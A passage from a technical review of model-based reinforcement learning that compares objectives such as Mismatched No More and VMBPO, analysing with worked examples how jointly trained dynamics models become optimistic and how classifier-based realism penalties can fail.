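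The method solved the task faster than Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning action values, even though Q-learning used the correct dynamics. It also beat VMBPO, a similar method that omits the logarithm of the reward. All methods received the same amount of data and number of updates, and the evaluation used the real dynamics.

Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the advantage over Q-learning to the model's optimism. This is plausible, since noise that leads to the goal gives the policy more imagined experience of success. But the method also transforms the rewards, and in a separate test on this grid, the logarithm was crucial to its performance. They also calculated the optimistic model from the true dynamics and the learned values instead of fitting it to data. The experiment therefore used the correct ratio of p to q, and it does not show how well the method works when the ratio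 is estimated.

A further experiment reused the optimistic model for three other goals on the same grid. Unlike an accurate model, this one is biased towards the original goal. For two of the new goals, Q-learning did about as well with the optimistic model as with the true dynamics. For the third, which lay on a similar route around the wall, Q-learning solved the task only with the optimistic model. The bias did no visible harm, but three goals on one small grid are too few to show that such models are generally safe to reuse.

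Eysenbach and colleagues checked the bound numerically using value iteration, which calculates values directly from known dynamics. Their objective stayed below the logarithm of real return throughout, while the objective of VMBPO exceeded its target. The main text presents this as a check of the discounted theorem, but according to the appendix the experiment also learned the discount weights of the tight variant. Because the experiment used a model without memory, they did not expect the objective to reach the logarithm of real return. The procedure diverged unless it averaged each new policy and model with the previous ones, so a valid bound does not guarantee that an algorithm for maximising it will converge.

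The check also used a reward of 1 per step before the goal instead of 0.001, which makes the simple bound much tighter. Suppose an agent reaches the goal after 18 steps without noise and stays there, earning 10 per step, with γ = 0.9 and an exact model. If each earlier step earns 1, the real return is about 23.5 and the bound converts to 14.1. If each earlier step earns 0.001, the real return is about 15 and the bound converts to 0.04. The second bound is valid but useless as an estimate of return. It can still guide the policy, because reaching the goal sooner raises it.

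### A local bound that guarantees improvement

The algorithm of Luo and colleagues, with its discrepancy term D, rests on an earlier and different lower bound:

V(π, real) ≥ V(π, model) − D(model, π).

Here V(π, real) is the real return of policy π, and V(π, model) is its imagined return. They thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to construct a useful bound of this form for all models and policies. Their bound holds only for policies within a distance δ of a reference policy, the policy from the previous round.

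D must meet three requirements. It must make the inequality true for policies near the reference policy, it must be zero when the model is exact, and the algorithm must be able to estimate it from runs of the reference policy in the environment, because otherwise every candidate policy would need new data. In each round, the algorithm chooses the policy and model that together maximise V(π, model) − D, while keeping the policy within the allowed distance of the reference policy.

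By the theorem, real return never falls from one round to the next if D meets the first two requirements, the model class contains the true dynamics, and the algorithm solves each maximisation exactly. To prove this, let π_k be the current policy, and let π_{k+1} and M_{k+1} be the policy and model chosen next.

1. The lower bound gives V(π_{k+1}, real) ≥ V(π_{k+1}, M_{k+1}) − D(M_{k+1}, π_{k+1}).
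2. The algorithm could have kept π_k and chosen the true dynamics as its model. The pair it did choose must score at least as high.
3. For the true dynamics D is zero, so that alternative scores exactly V(π_k, real).

Together these steps give V(π_{k+1}, real) ≥ V(π_k, real). Luo and colleagues also prove that the returns converge to the return of a locally optimal policy, meaning that no nearby policy has a higher return. If a nearby policy were better, pairing it with the true dynamics would have given a higher score in some round.

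The proof requires the bound to be exact for the true dynamics, and the objective of Eysenbach and colleagues is not. In the earlier example, policy A scores 0.63 under an exact model although its real average is 2.05, so a higher-scoring replacement can have a lower real return. But the bound of Eysenbach and colleagues doesn't need a nearby reference policy or a model class that contains the true dynamics. Luo and colleagues' theorem assumes that the class contains them. If it doesn't, the alternative in step 2 is unavailable and real return can fall. Luo and colleagues note that removing this assumption is an open problem.

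### What the discrepancy term measures

To construct D, Luo and colleagues prove an exact formula for the gap between imagined and real return:

V(π, model) − V(π, real) = γ/(1−γ) · E[Δ(s,a)],

Δ(s,a) = E_q[V(s')] − E_p[V(s')].

In this formula, V(s') is the ordinary value of the next state inside the model. The outer average is over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the environment, with later steps discounted. The proof uses runs that follow the environment for j steps and the model afterwards. Increasing j by one switches a single transition from the model to the environment, and adding up the resulting changes in return gives the whole gap.

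Δ(s,a) is positive wherever the model flatters the policy. In the earlier problem with γ = 0.5, the best model raises the probability of the good state from 0.2 to 0.44 and overvalues the next state by about 4.35. The starting state accounts for half the discounted visits and the factor in front equals 1, so the gap is about 2.17, the difference between the imagined return of 5.97 and the real return of 3.8.

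An algorithm cannot apply this formula directly to every candidate policy, because it would have to run each one in the real environment to see which states it visits. Luo and colleagues instead use the states that the reference policy visits and add a term to account for the difference. One version of D uses the average absolute value of Δ plus δ times the largest absolute value of Δ over all states. This version meets the first two requirements, but a finite set of runs cannot reliably reveal the largest value, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the term is difficult to optimise.

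Another version uses the distance between predicted and actual next states. It assumes deterministic dynamics and a value function that changes by at most L times the distance between two states. If B is the largest possible size of a state, the policy-change term is 2(γ/(1−γ))²δB when L is 1. For B = 1 and δ = 0.01, this equals about 1.6 at γ = 0.9 and 196 at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest returns are 10 and 100, so the bound is useless in practice at γ = 0.99. This fixed term also stays positive when the model is exact, which violates the second requirement. Replacing B with the model's largest prediction error fixes this but again requires a maximum over all states.

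### Why maximising the local bound is optimistic

The algorithm maximises the bound over models as well as policies. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best score for any allowed policy equals its real return, because the true dynamics achieve that score and the inequality rules out a higher one. At the maximum, the chosen model therefore satisfies

V(π, model) = V(π, real) + D(model, π).

Since D is never negative, the chosen model can overestimate the new policy's return but not underestimate it. Real return still does not fall, because the algorithm subtracts D before comparing policies.

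In the risky/safe example, the guarantee depends on the size of D. Suppose D is c times the error in q(G) when the policy takes the risky action. Each unit of error changes the imagined return by 9, so the bound is valid if c is at least 9. At c = 9, every model with q(G) of 0.2 or more scores exactly 2.8, so the accurate model ties with the most flattering one. At c = 20, only the accurate model reaches 2.8. At c = 5, the bound fails. The model with q(G) = 1 then scores 10 − 4 = 6, and the policy chooses the risky action, with a real return of 2.8, over the safe action, which returns 4.

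Luo and colleagues intend the optimism, and describe their algorithm as choosing the most optimistic model among those that estimate values accurately, which extends the principle behind UCRL2 to neural networks without explicit confidence intervals. With finite data, the estimate of D covers mainly the places that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, a favourable prediction raises imagined return while adding little to that estimate, which encourages the policy to explore there and collect the missing data. But in their experiments, maximising imagined return over the model could make training unstable, and their practical algorithm omits this step.

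## A similar objective that rewards variance

*Variational Model-based Policy Optimization* (Chow, Ryu and colleagues, 2020) trained a dynamics model and a policy on one objective that included the realism penalty, a year before *Mismatched No More* did. Its method, VMBPO, uses the reward instead of its logarithm. Training the model can therefore push the objective above real return, and the excess tends to be larger for policies whose returns vary more.

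### Success as an observation

VMBPO comes from *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as a problem of statistical inference. This approach adds an imaginary yes-or-no observation to each step, recording whether the step was "optimal". Chow and colleagues set the probability of a yes to exp(η·r(s,a)), where the temperature η is positive. For this to be a probability, rewards must not exceed zero. Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward meets this condition.

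A run whose rewards sum to R gets a yes at every step with probability exp(ηR). For a policy π acting in the environment, the log-probability of complete success is therefore log E_p[exp(ηR)]. Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on it, by the same steps as for *Mismatched No More*:

log E_p[exp(ηR)] ≥ E_q[ηR + Σ(log π(a|s) − log q(a|s)) + Σ(log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a))].

The right-hand side is VMBPO's objective. Its last sum is the realism penalty. The sum before it penalises a new policy q(a|s) for moving away from the baseline policy π.

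### Two alternating steps

The first step holds the baseline policy fixed and looks for the model and new policy that maximise the objective. The solutions are

q*(s'|s,a) ∝ p(s'|s,a) · exp(V(s')) and q*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)),

where V and Q include the factor η and the penalties. The second step updates the baseline policy, using only runs that the model generates. In their experiments, Chow and colleagues simply copied the new policy into the baseline.

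The practical algorithm trains the model by maximum likelihood on recorded transitions, weighting each one by exp(ηr + V(s') − Q(s,a)). The weight exceeds 1 when the transition turned out better than the value estimate. In the risky/safe example with η = 1, outcome G gets a weight of about 5 and outcome B about 0.0006. If the data contain 20 lucky and 80 unlucky attempts, the unlucky ones have a total weight of about 0.05, compared with about 100 for the lucky ones. The weighting can therefore almost erase a recorded outcome, but it cannot add one that is missing from the data, although the network may still generalise wrongly.

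### The exponentiated return

When the model and new policy reach their best values, the bound is exact and the objective equals log E_p[exp(ηR)]. Dividing by η converts it to units of reward. Eysenbach and colleagues quote the expansion

(1/η) log E_p[exp(ηR)] = E_p[R] + (η/2) · Var_p[R] + smaller terms for small η.

This exponentiated return is never below the expected return, and the two are equal only if every run has the same return. A high value therefore doesn't guarantee a high real return, since part of it may come from variance.

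The objective is thus a lower bound on a quantity that is an upper bound on real return. If the model is accurate and the new policy equals the baseline, both penalties are zero and the converted objective equals real return. If only the model then changes, any increase in the objective overstates real return. In *Mismatched No More*, by contrast, the objective is usually too low when the model is accurate, and training the model reduces the shortfall.

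Discounting can add a second distortion. Chow and colleagues suggest handling endless tasks by letting each step end the run with probability 1−γ. Whether the run ends is then also random, and if rewards are positive, the best model makes ending less likely. At γ = 0.99 and η = 1, a steady reward above about 0.01 per step makes the average of exp(ηR) infinite, because exp(ηR) grows faster with the length of the run than the probability of a run that long shrinks. The version that Eysenbach and colleagues analyse avoids this problem by exponentiating the discounted sum of rewards instead.

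### The risky action at different temperatures

The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, so its expected return is 2.8 and its variance is 12.96. In the table, the score is the exponentiated return. The safe action scores 4 at every temperature.

| η | Best model's q(G) | Score of the risky action | Expected return + η/2 × variance | Imagined return of the risky action | Choice by score |
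|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.215 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.93 | safe |
| 0.1 | 0.381 | 3.56 | 3.45 | 4.43 | safe |
| 0.2 | 0.602 | 4.49 | 4.10 | 6.42 | risky |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 8.39 | 9.28 | 10.00 | risky |

The policy's choice changes at η ≈ 0.15. Below this temperature, the model still overestimates the risky action's return, but not by enough to change the choice. At η = 0.1, this holds only if the policy's reward includes the realism penalty, because the imagined return without the penalty is 4.43, which already exceeds 4.

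Alternating between the two steps settles on whichever action scores higher. Suppose the baseline policy starts with equal probability on each action. At η = 1, one round raises the probability of the risky action to 99%. At η = 0.1, one round lowers it to 49%, and a hundred rounds lower it to about 1%.

At high temperatures, bad outcomes barely affect the score. An outcome with reward x and probability p guarantees a score of at least x − log(1/p)/η, however bad the alternatives are. For G at η = 1, this bound is 10 − 1.61 = 8.39, which equals the full score to two decimal places. If B's reward were −1,000 instead of 1, the risky action would still score 8.39, although its expected return would be −798.

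No temperature is safe in general, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying η by ten, while adding a constant to both actions' rewards has no effect in this single-step problem. Under the objective of *Mismatched No More*, adding a constant can change the choice, but multiplying every reward by ten does not.

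### The three-state experiment

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the preference for variance in a problem with three states. The agent can move to a left state or a right state. The right state gives a slightly higher reward, but wind knocks the agent out of it with 50% probability, so going left has the higher expected return. Their method learned to go left, while VMBPO went right and received lower returns with higher variance.

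A one-step simplification shows why. Suppose the left state gives a reward of 10, and the right state gives 12 if the agent stays and 0 if the wind moves it, which happens half the time. The expected returns are 10 and 6. At η = 1, the right state scores 11.3 against 10 for the left, because a 50% chance of failure lowers its score by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69. If all rewards were ten times smaller, the right state would score 0.77 against 1 for the left, and VMBPO would correctly choose the left state.

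The experiment therefore shows a fault that VMBPO can have, but not how often it would matter. Eysenbach and colleagues, who advocate a competing method, designed and ran the test. They report η = 1 for their grid-world comparisons, and under the formula, a small enough temperature would also have made VMBPO go left in the three-state problem. The result is still credible because it follows from the objective and does not depend on how well anyone tuned the algorithm.

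### What VMBPO achieved on benchmarks

Chow and colleagues wanted to keep errors in simulated data from harming the policy, not to reward risk. They saw a shared objective as a way to make the model useful to the policy. They argue that the weights focus model learning on regions with higher anticipated return.

They compared VMBPO with other methods on a pendulum task and five simulated robot tasks. The table gives average final returns on the three walking and running tasks, first with each method's best settings and then across all the settings they tried. MBPO fits its model by ordinary likelihood training.

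| Task | VMBPO, best settings | MBPO, best settings | VMBPO, all settings | MBPO, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,695 | 2,203 | 2,137 | 1,690 |
| Walker2D | 3,592 | 3,575 | 2,818 | 2,356 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,712 | 10,652 | 8,645 | 7,573 |

With the best settings, VMBPO has a clear lead only on Hopper, where the standard deviations are about 900 for both methods. Another model-based method, PETS, scored higher on HalfCheetah, at 13,273. VMBPO's advantage is more consistent across all settings, which supports the claim that it is less sensitive to tuning.

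These benchmarks are a poor test of the preference for luck. HalfCheetah, for example, has deterministic dynamics, so there are no lucky transitions to exaggerate. A network too small to fit the dynamics treats part of them as random, so some optimism is still possible. But Wei and colleagues point out that Chow and colleagues did not evaluate how the biased model affects the agent's behaviour.

A practical variant of *Mismatched No More* later outperformed VMBPO's published results on three locomotion tasks. But that variant trains its policy on the ordinary reward, without the logarithm, so the comparison cannot show what the logarithm contributes.

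The optimistic model also makes an action's value easier to estimate. It allows the value to be computed as a plain average over the model's outcomes, minus the penalty, rather than as the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which is difficult to estimate from samples. Chow and colleagues also tried a version that learns exponentiated values directly from real data, but it was unstable and reached only 4,647 on HalfCheetah.

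### Reversing the sign

The exponentiated return is a standard measure in risk-sensitive control, where designers choose it deliberately. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, use it without a learned dynamics model and allow negative temperatures. Positive temperatures produce risk-seeking policies, and negative temperatures produce risk-averse ones. They had the same numerical trouble on cartpole, where learning exponentiated values directly gave an optimal policy at only one of four temperatures between −1 and 1. Learning the logarithm of these values, with normalised and clipped gradients, succeeded at all four.

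With a negative temperature, Jensen's inequality ensures that the score never exceeds the expected return, a guarantee that VMBPO lacks. At −0.1, the risky action scores 2.26, below its expected return of 2.8. The corresponding model is pessimistic and gives G a probability of only 0.09. But this model minimises imagined return plus a penalty for departing from the environment, while the policy maximises its score. The method was meant to give the model and policy a shared objective, and they no longer have one.

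### Why conditioning on success produces optimism

Levine described the underlying fault two years before VMBPO. Control as inference calculates which actions the agent probably took, given that every step was optimal. In a random environment, the same calculation also revises the probabilities of outcomes. If we hear that a gambler left the casino rich, we can reasonably infer that the gambler was lucky, but we would be wrong to predict the same luck on the next visit.

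The risky action shows the calculation. Subtracting 10 from every reward and setting η = 1 gives G a success probability of 1 and B one of about 0.0001. Given the risky action and success, the probability of G is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.9995,

which is VMBPO's best model. As a statement about past successes it is correct. Planning with it amounts to assuming that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, at a price for departing from the true probabilities. Levine observes that an agent with even slight influence of this kind would remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes of risky actions. He warns that the resulting policies can be disastrous in practice.

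His remedy is to set q(s'|s,a) equal to p(s'|s,a) and optimise only the policy. The realism penalty is then zero, and the value of an action becomes

Q(s,a) = ηr(s,a) + E_p[V(s')],

with an ordinary average over next states in place of the logarithm of an average exponential. At η = 1 the risky action scores 2.8 and the safe one 4. The objective still rewards randomness in the policy, so with a uniform baseline the agent takes the risky action 23% of the time. Raising η to 5 reduces this to about 0.2%. With the dynamics fixed, a higher temperature makes the agent choose the better action more reliably, whereas in VMBPO it strengthens the preference for luck.

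The remedy makes the bound inexact in random environments, because the distribution that would make it exact includes the altered dynamics. Levine calls this departure from the standard inference framework somewhat unsatisfying.

For model-based learning, the larger drawback is that the learned model disappears from the objective, so the averages require outcomes from the real environment. Chow and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which fixes the dynamics in this way and therefore needs real samples where VMBPO can use simulated ones. A designer could replace p with a likelihood-trained model, and training would then not push the model to flatter the policy. But this brings back the usual loop, with its objective mismatch and accidental model errors that the policy can exploit. It also gives up whatever help an optimistic model provides for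 exploration.

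## How unrealistic transitions are penalised, and where the penalty fails

Levine's remedy removes the realism penalty by holding the dynamics fixed. A method that trains the model on the joint objective has to calculate the penalty, log p(s'|s,a) − log q(s'|s,a), but p is unknown. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the whole difference with a classifier, a network that outputs the probability C(s,a,s') that a transition came from the environment rather than the model.

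### From a classifier to a probability ratio

To train the classifier, the algorithm takes a recorded transition and generates a second next state from the model for the same state and action. Training raises log C for the recorded transition and log(1 − C) for the generated one. A next state s' appears among the recorded transitions with probability p and among the generated ones with probability q, so its contribution to the average is

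p · log C + q · log(1 − C).

This is largest at C* = p/(p + q). The odds C*/(1 − C*) then equal p/q, and their logarithm is the realism penalty.

In the risky/safe example, the best model gives the lucky outcome G a probability of 0.714, though its true probability is 0.2. The best classifier outputs 0.2/0.914 ≈ 0.22 for G and 0.8/1.086 ≈ 0.74 for B. The log-odds are −1.27 and 1.03, the same penalties as those calculated from the known probabilities.

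The derivation assumes equal numbers of recorded and generated transitions. Otherwise the odds need a correction for the class proportions, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes for the same estimator. With nine recorded transitions for every generated one, uncorrected log-odds are too high by log 9 ≈ 2.2. This error is the same for every next state, so it doesn't change the model's best predictions. But at γ = 0.99 the discounted errors add up to 220, and the objective is no longer a lower bound.

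The derivation also assumes that both sets of transitions start from the same states and actions. *DARA* (2022), a method for learning from recorded data when two environments have different dynamics, cannot rely on this, so it trains a second classifier on states and actions alone and subtracts its log-odds. *SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the realism penalty to train policies from a fixed dataset, comparing recorded transitions with rollouts of the current policy. Its estimate of the penalty has no such correction, so it also penalises states and actions that are merely rarer in the data than in the rollouts.

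### How training finds the classifier's errors

Suppose the classifier's log-odds for a next state are too high by e(s'). The objective then rises by the average of e over the model's predictions. If this rise exceeds the gap between the objective and the logarithm of real return, the objective is no longer a lower bound on that logarithm. For a single step, the gap is zero at the best model, so any positive average error breaks the bound. The guarantee therefore needs the best possible classifier, and Eysenbach and colleagues name the classifier term as the main limitation of their paper.

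Errors in both directions might seem likely to cancel. But the average runs over the model's own predictions, and training changes those. Repeating the one-step derivation with the error included gives

q ∝ p · R · exp(e), with a converted objective of E_p[R · exp(e)].

The trained model therefore favours the next states whose realism the classifier overrates most.

If the classifier's odds for G are twice the correct value and its odds for B are correct, the best model's q(G) rises from 0.714 to 0.833 and the converted objective rises from 2.8 to 4.8. The safe action is worth only 4, so the policy takes the risky one. The policy switches once the odds for G reach 1.6 times the correct value, when the classifier outputs 0.29 for G instead of 0.20.

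Normalising the odds removes part of this error. Correct odds average 1 over the model's predictions, since the sum of q · p/q is 1. With the doubled odds, the average is 1.2, and dividing by 1.2 lowers the score from 4.8 to 4.0. This equals the safe action's score but is still well above the real return of 2.8.

Small errors also add up over long runs. Suppose every reward is the same and the errors follow a bell curve across many possible next states, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best model then gains σ²/2 per step, or σ²/(2(1−γ)) in total. At γ = 0.99, a σ of 0.1 overstates the return by about 65%, and a σ of 1 overstates it by a factor of e^50.

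These results assume that the classifier stays accurate as the model changes. Between classifier updates, the model's loss treats the log-odds as a fixed score for each next state, and enough model updates would put all the probability on the highest-scoring state. If the model in the risky/safe example starts out accurate, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for both outcomes and the penalty is zero. Training then pushes q(G) towards 1 until the next classifier update lowers G's score. Luo, Li and colleagues report that imprecise classifiers make training unstable, and they too call classifier accuracy their main limitation.

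*Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train video world models to score well on two general-purpose reward models. Some of the generated videos got high scores while violating the task. These reward models rate videos rather than the realism of single transitions, but training against them creates the same incentive to exploit their errors.

The policy has this incentive too. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) warns that a robot policy may discover plausible but physically wrong rollouts that a vision-language model accepts as successes. It penalises rollouts on which that model's verdicts disagree. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead uses a separate learned model to give each imagined rollout a hallucination score. Both remedies rely on a further learned signal, which can also be wrong.

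### When real and predicted transitions barely overlap

The penalty matters most where p and q differ most, but a classifier is least reliable there. According to *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), the method typically works well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. More data helps little, because the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

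*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two distant bell curves. If the samples from the two curves do not mix, a classifier can separate them perfectly, and its log-odds grow without limit even though the true ratio is finite. The number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the curves. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites tests in which poor overlap or unequal sample sizes severely biased the estimated ratios.

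A dynamics model can easily reach 20 nats. If p and q are bell curves of equal width over 20 independent state variables, a prediction error of 1.4 standard deviations in each variable is enough. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026), which estimates ratios by a different method, suggests plotting the log ratios as a diagnostic because they explode when the overlap is small.

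Designers use several tricks to keep the classifier's output from becoming extreme. In their robot experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues added noise to its inputs, which makes the two sets of transitions overlap more. They also used label smoothing, training the classifier towards 0.1 instead of 0 for generated transitions. The best classifier's odds then become (p + 0.1q)/(0.9q), which is never below 1/9. The penalty for an impossible transition is therefore at most 2.2 nats instead of infinite. DARA clips its correction to between −10 and 10, which also makes the penalty finite.

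Because the penalty is finite, a model can still predict impossible events. In a deterministic environment with this label smoothing, an impossible next state becomes worth predicting once its value exceeds the true state's by more than 2.4. If the difference is 4, the best model gives the impossible state a probability of 0.81. In a robot puck-pushing experiment, the learned model predicted that the puck would move towards the arm before the arm had touched it. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the finite penalty may also have contributed.

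It is also hard to know when a classifier has finished learning. Eysenbach and colleagues found that its loss often levelled off after about 10,000 batches, then began falling again between 20,000 and 200,000.

### What a weaker penalty allows

Many algorithms multiply the penalty by a weight c. The one-step objective becomes E_q[log R + c(log p − log q)], and the same derivation as before gives

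q ∝ p · R^(1/c), with a maximum of c · log E_p[R^(1/c)].

The average penalty is never positive, so a weight above 1 only lowers the objective and the bound still holds. With a weight below 1, the maximum exceeds the logarithm of real return whenever the return is uncertain. The table shows the risky action, whose real return is 2.8. The safe action scores 4 at every weight.

| Weight c | Best model's q(G) | Imagined return | Joint objective, converted | Choice by joint objective |
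|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 4.97 | 2.05 | safe |
| 1 | 0.71 | 7.43 | 2.80 | safe |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 9.29 | 4.00 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 9.65 | 4.56 | risky |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 8.51 | risky |

The policy switches to the risky action once c falls to about 0.6. As c approaches zero, the score approaches 10, the reward of the best possible outcome. The temperature η in VMBPO has the same role. It corresponds to 1/c, and VMBPO uses the reward itself instead of its logarithm.

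Practical weights are often far below 1. *Mismatched No More* omits the factor 1−γ in front of the log reward in its main-text formula for the estimated augmented reward, but includes it in the appendix. Taken literally, the main-text formula is equivalent to using c = 1−γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

In *Simplifying Model-Based RL*, Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) extend the joint objective to models that predict compact representations of observations. Their theory requires a weight of c = 1, but they use 0.1 in the policy's reward because it slightly improved the results. They also replace the log reward with the raw reward, which they argue is equivalent to changing the weight. They acknowledge that the objective is then not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

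This second change can be the larger one. For rewards near 1, replacing (1−γ) log r with r makes the reward 1/(1−γ) times as important relative to the penalty. At γ = 0.99, that is like reducing c from 1 to 0.01.

In SAMBO-RL, the theoretical weight on the penalty, relative to the log reward, is 1/((1−γ)γ^t), which is at least 100 at γ = 0.99. The half-cheetah experiments used weights between 0 and 0.05, so even the highest was at least 2,000 times smaller than the theory requires. As the weight increased, performance first improved and then declined. Luo, Li and colleagues attribute this to over-optimism at low weights and excessive caution at high ones.

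A small weight is useful because it also scales down the classifier's errors. At c = 0.1, an error of 10 nats in the log-odds changes the policy's reward by only 1. However, a small weight lets the model inflate the probability of good outcomes more freely, and the objective no longer guarantees a minimum real return.

### Deleting outcomes and inventing them

The model's average realism penalty is −KL(q‖p), where

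KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q − log p].

Likelihood training minimises the divergence in the other direction,

KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p − log q].

The first averages over outcomes that the model predicts, and the second averages over outcomes that occur in the environment, so they assign small penalties to different false predictions. The table gives the penalty, in nats, for changing an accurate model and rescaling the other probabilities so that the total remains one.

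| Change to an accurate model | KL(q‖p), realism penalty | KL(p‖q), likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a disaster of probability 0.01 | 0.010 | infinite |
| Reduce it from 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Reduce it from 0.01 to 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| Give an impossible success a probability of 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 |

An exact realism penalty prevents a flattering model from inventing a success, but it barely penalises the model for deleting a rare disaster. This small penalty matches the disaster's effect on return. If a disaster has a 1% chance of occurring and yields almost no reward, and all other outcomes are equally good, it lowers real return by about 1%. Deleting it incurs a penalty of 0.010 nats, which lowers the converted objective by the same 1%. The penalty does not account for harm that the reward leaves out, such as a breach of a safety limit.

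Likelihood training has the opposite weakness. Suppose the objective were E_q[log R] − KL(p‖q), and the model could also predict an impossible jackpot with a reward of 1,000 after the risky action. The model that maximises this objective would assign a probability of 0.84 to the jackpot, 0.04 to G and 0.12 to B. The realism penalty at full weight would keep the jackpot's probability at zero.

Likelihood training also gives limited protection, because its penalty is infinite only when an outcome is deleted completely. Making the disaster 10,000 times less likely adds just 0.082 nats to the loss. A model trained for return as well as likelihood can therefore keep every real outcome and still give the bad ones negligible probability. *Optimistic World Models* relies on this kind of penalty, since it fits recorded data while pushing predictions towards high reward. A method could use both terms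 to rule out complete deletion and impossible outcomes, but the penalty for moderate shifts in probability would still be small.

### A grid world with a coarse model

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the penalty on a model too simple to represent its environment. The environment was a 15×15 grid with obstacles and deterministic moves, a reward of 1 per step and 100 at the goal, and γ = 0.9. The model used the same dynamics for all nine squares of each 3×3 block, averaging the effect of each action over the block. It therefore predicted that a move blocked by an obstacle would sometimes succeed.

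The agent solved the task when its reward included the classifier term, avoiding the walls that the model represented incorrectly. Without the term, it tried to go through a wall and never reached the goal.

In a deterministic environment, any probability the coarse model gives to a wrong square is for an impossible transition, so the penalty is infinite. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theory, since the best policy would never visit such states, but it makes optimisation difficult. They therefore added label smoothing with a parameter of 0.7. The appendix does not give the formula, but under the usual two-sided definition, the classifier's output would stay between 0.35 and 0.65, and the penalty for any transition could not exceed 0.62 nats. For an agent next to the goal, arriving one step later loses about 0.46 on the same scale, so even this limited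 penalty could justify a short detour.

The test provides little evidence about estimated penalties. The main text describes a classifier of limited capacity, but according to the appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues calculated its output from the true and learned dynamics. The model's errors also came from averaging, not from training on return, so the experiment shows that the penalty protects against accidental errors, but not that it protects against flattery.

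SAMBO-RL includes a similar test on a one-dimensional grid. When trained on the ordinary reward with a model that overestimated returns, the policy reached the best possible return early in training and then lost it. With the penalty, it kept that return.

The penalty does not always help. On the random 10×10 grid, removing the classifier term had little effect and may have slightly improved performance. One possible reason is that the penalty changes the policy only when it differs between the available choices. It did differ on the coarse grid, where routes near walls had much higher penalties than routes through open space.

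### States and actions without data

Likelihood training has no term for state-action pairs that the agent has never recorded. The classifier has no examples of such pairs either, because its generated transitions start from recorded states and actions, so its output for them is an extrapolation. If that output happens to be 0.5, the penalty is zero whatever the model predicts.

In the algorithm of Eysenbach and colleagues, the model's own loss does not directly train its predictions at states outside the recorded data, but optimism learned at recorded states can still affect those predictions through shared parameters.

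The policy then selects among these uncontrolled predictions. Suppose ten untried actions are equally good, and their estimated scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten scores will be too high by about 1.5 on average. A policy that maximises the score therefore tends to move towards places where the model's predictions are too favourable and the classifier doesn't detect the error.

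The penalty can still fail when there are only a few recorded attempts, because even a perfectly trained classifier compares the model with the recorded frequencies, not the true probabilities. In the risky/safe example, the risky action looks better than the safe one if more than a third of the recorded attempts were lucky. The chance of this is 26% with five attempts and 9% with twenty. Rare disasters are harder to capture, because one with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 recorded attempts. When it doesn't appear, likelihood training favours removing it from the model.

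Recent work on large video models also links failures to poor data coverage. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, reports that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) examined a Dreamer 4 model with 350 million parameters, trained on 427 hours of video from 210 tasks. It traced hallucinations to the image encoder and decoder, the dynamics model and multi-step rollouts, and linked them to gaps in the data. Signals inside the model helped predict where hallucinations would occur, and as few as 50 additional trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an unfamiliar environment.

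Methods for detecting unfamiliar states can have the same weakness as the classifier. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates changes in density along imagined rollouts with a network trained on noisy versions of recorded features, but applies that network to clean, imagined features. According to the paper, choosing a familiar noise level does not remove this mismatch.

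*WoVR* starts some imagined rollouts at critical moments in the middle of a task, especially near failures of the current policy, to keep them closer to the data. Fewer prediction errors then build up before the outcome. In the paper's example, a rollout from the beginning of the task ended in a false success, while one that started near the critical moment correctly predicted failure.

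## Which terms restrain the model in working algorithms

Eysenbach and colleagues ran their full method, which trains the model and the policy on the same augmented reward, only on small grids and the three-state problem. On simulated robots they used a variant called MnM-approx, which trains the model with the theory's loss but the policy on the ordinary reward. The lower bound does not cover this combination, so a flattering model can mislead the policy unless something else in the code restrains it. Two related algorithms, ALM and SLBO, also differ from the theory published with them. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading world-model agents, fit their models to recorded experience rather than training them on the policy's objective.

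### MnM-approx and the ordinary reward

In MnM-approx, the model predicts next states from recorded states and actions, and training maximises

E_q[V(s') + log(C/(1 − C))].

V(s') is the estimated value of the predicted state, and C is the classifier's output, whose log-odds estimate the realism penalty. The policy maximises the discounted sum of ordinary rewards r(s,a), without the logarithm or the classifier term.

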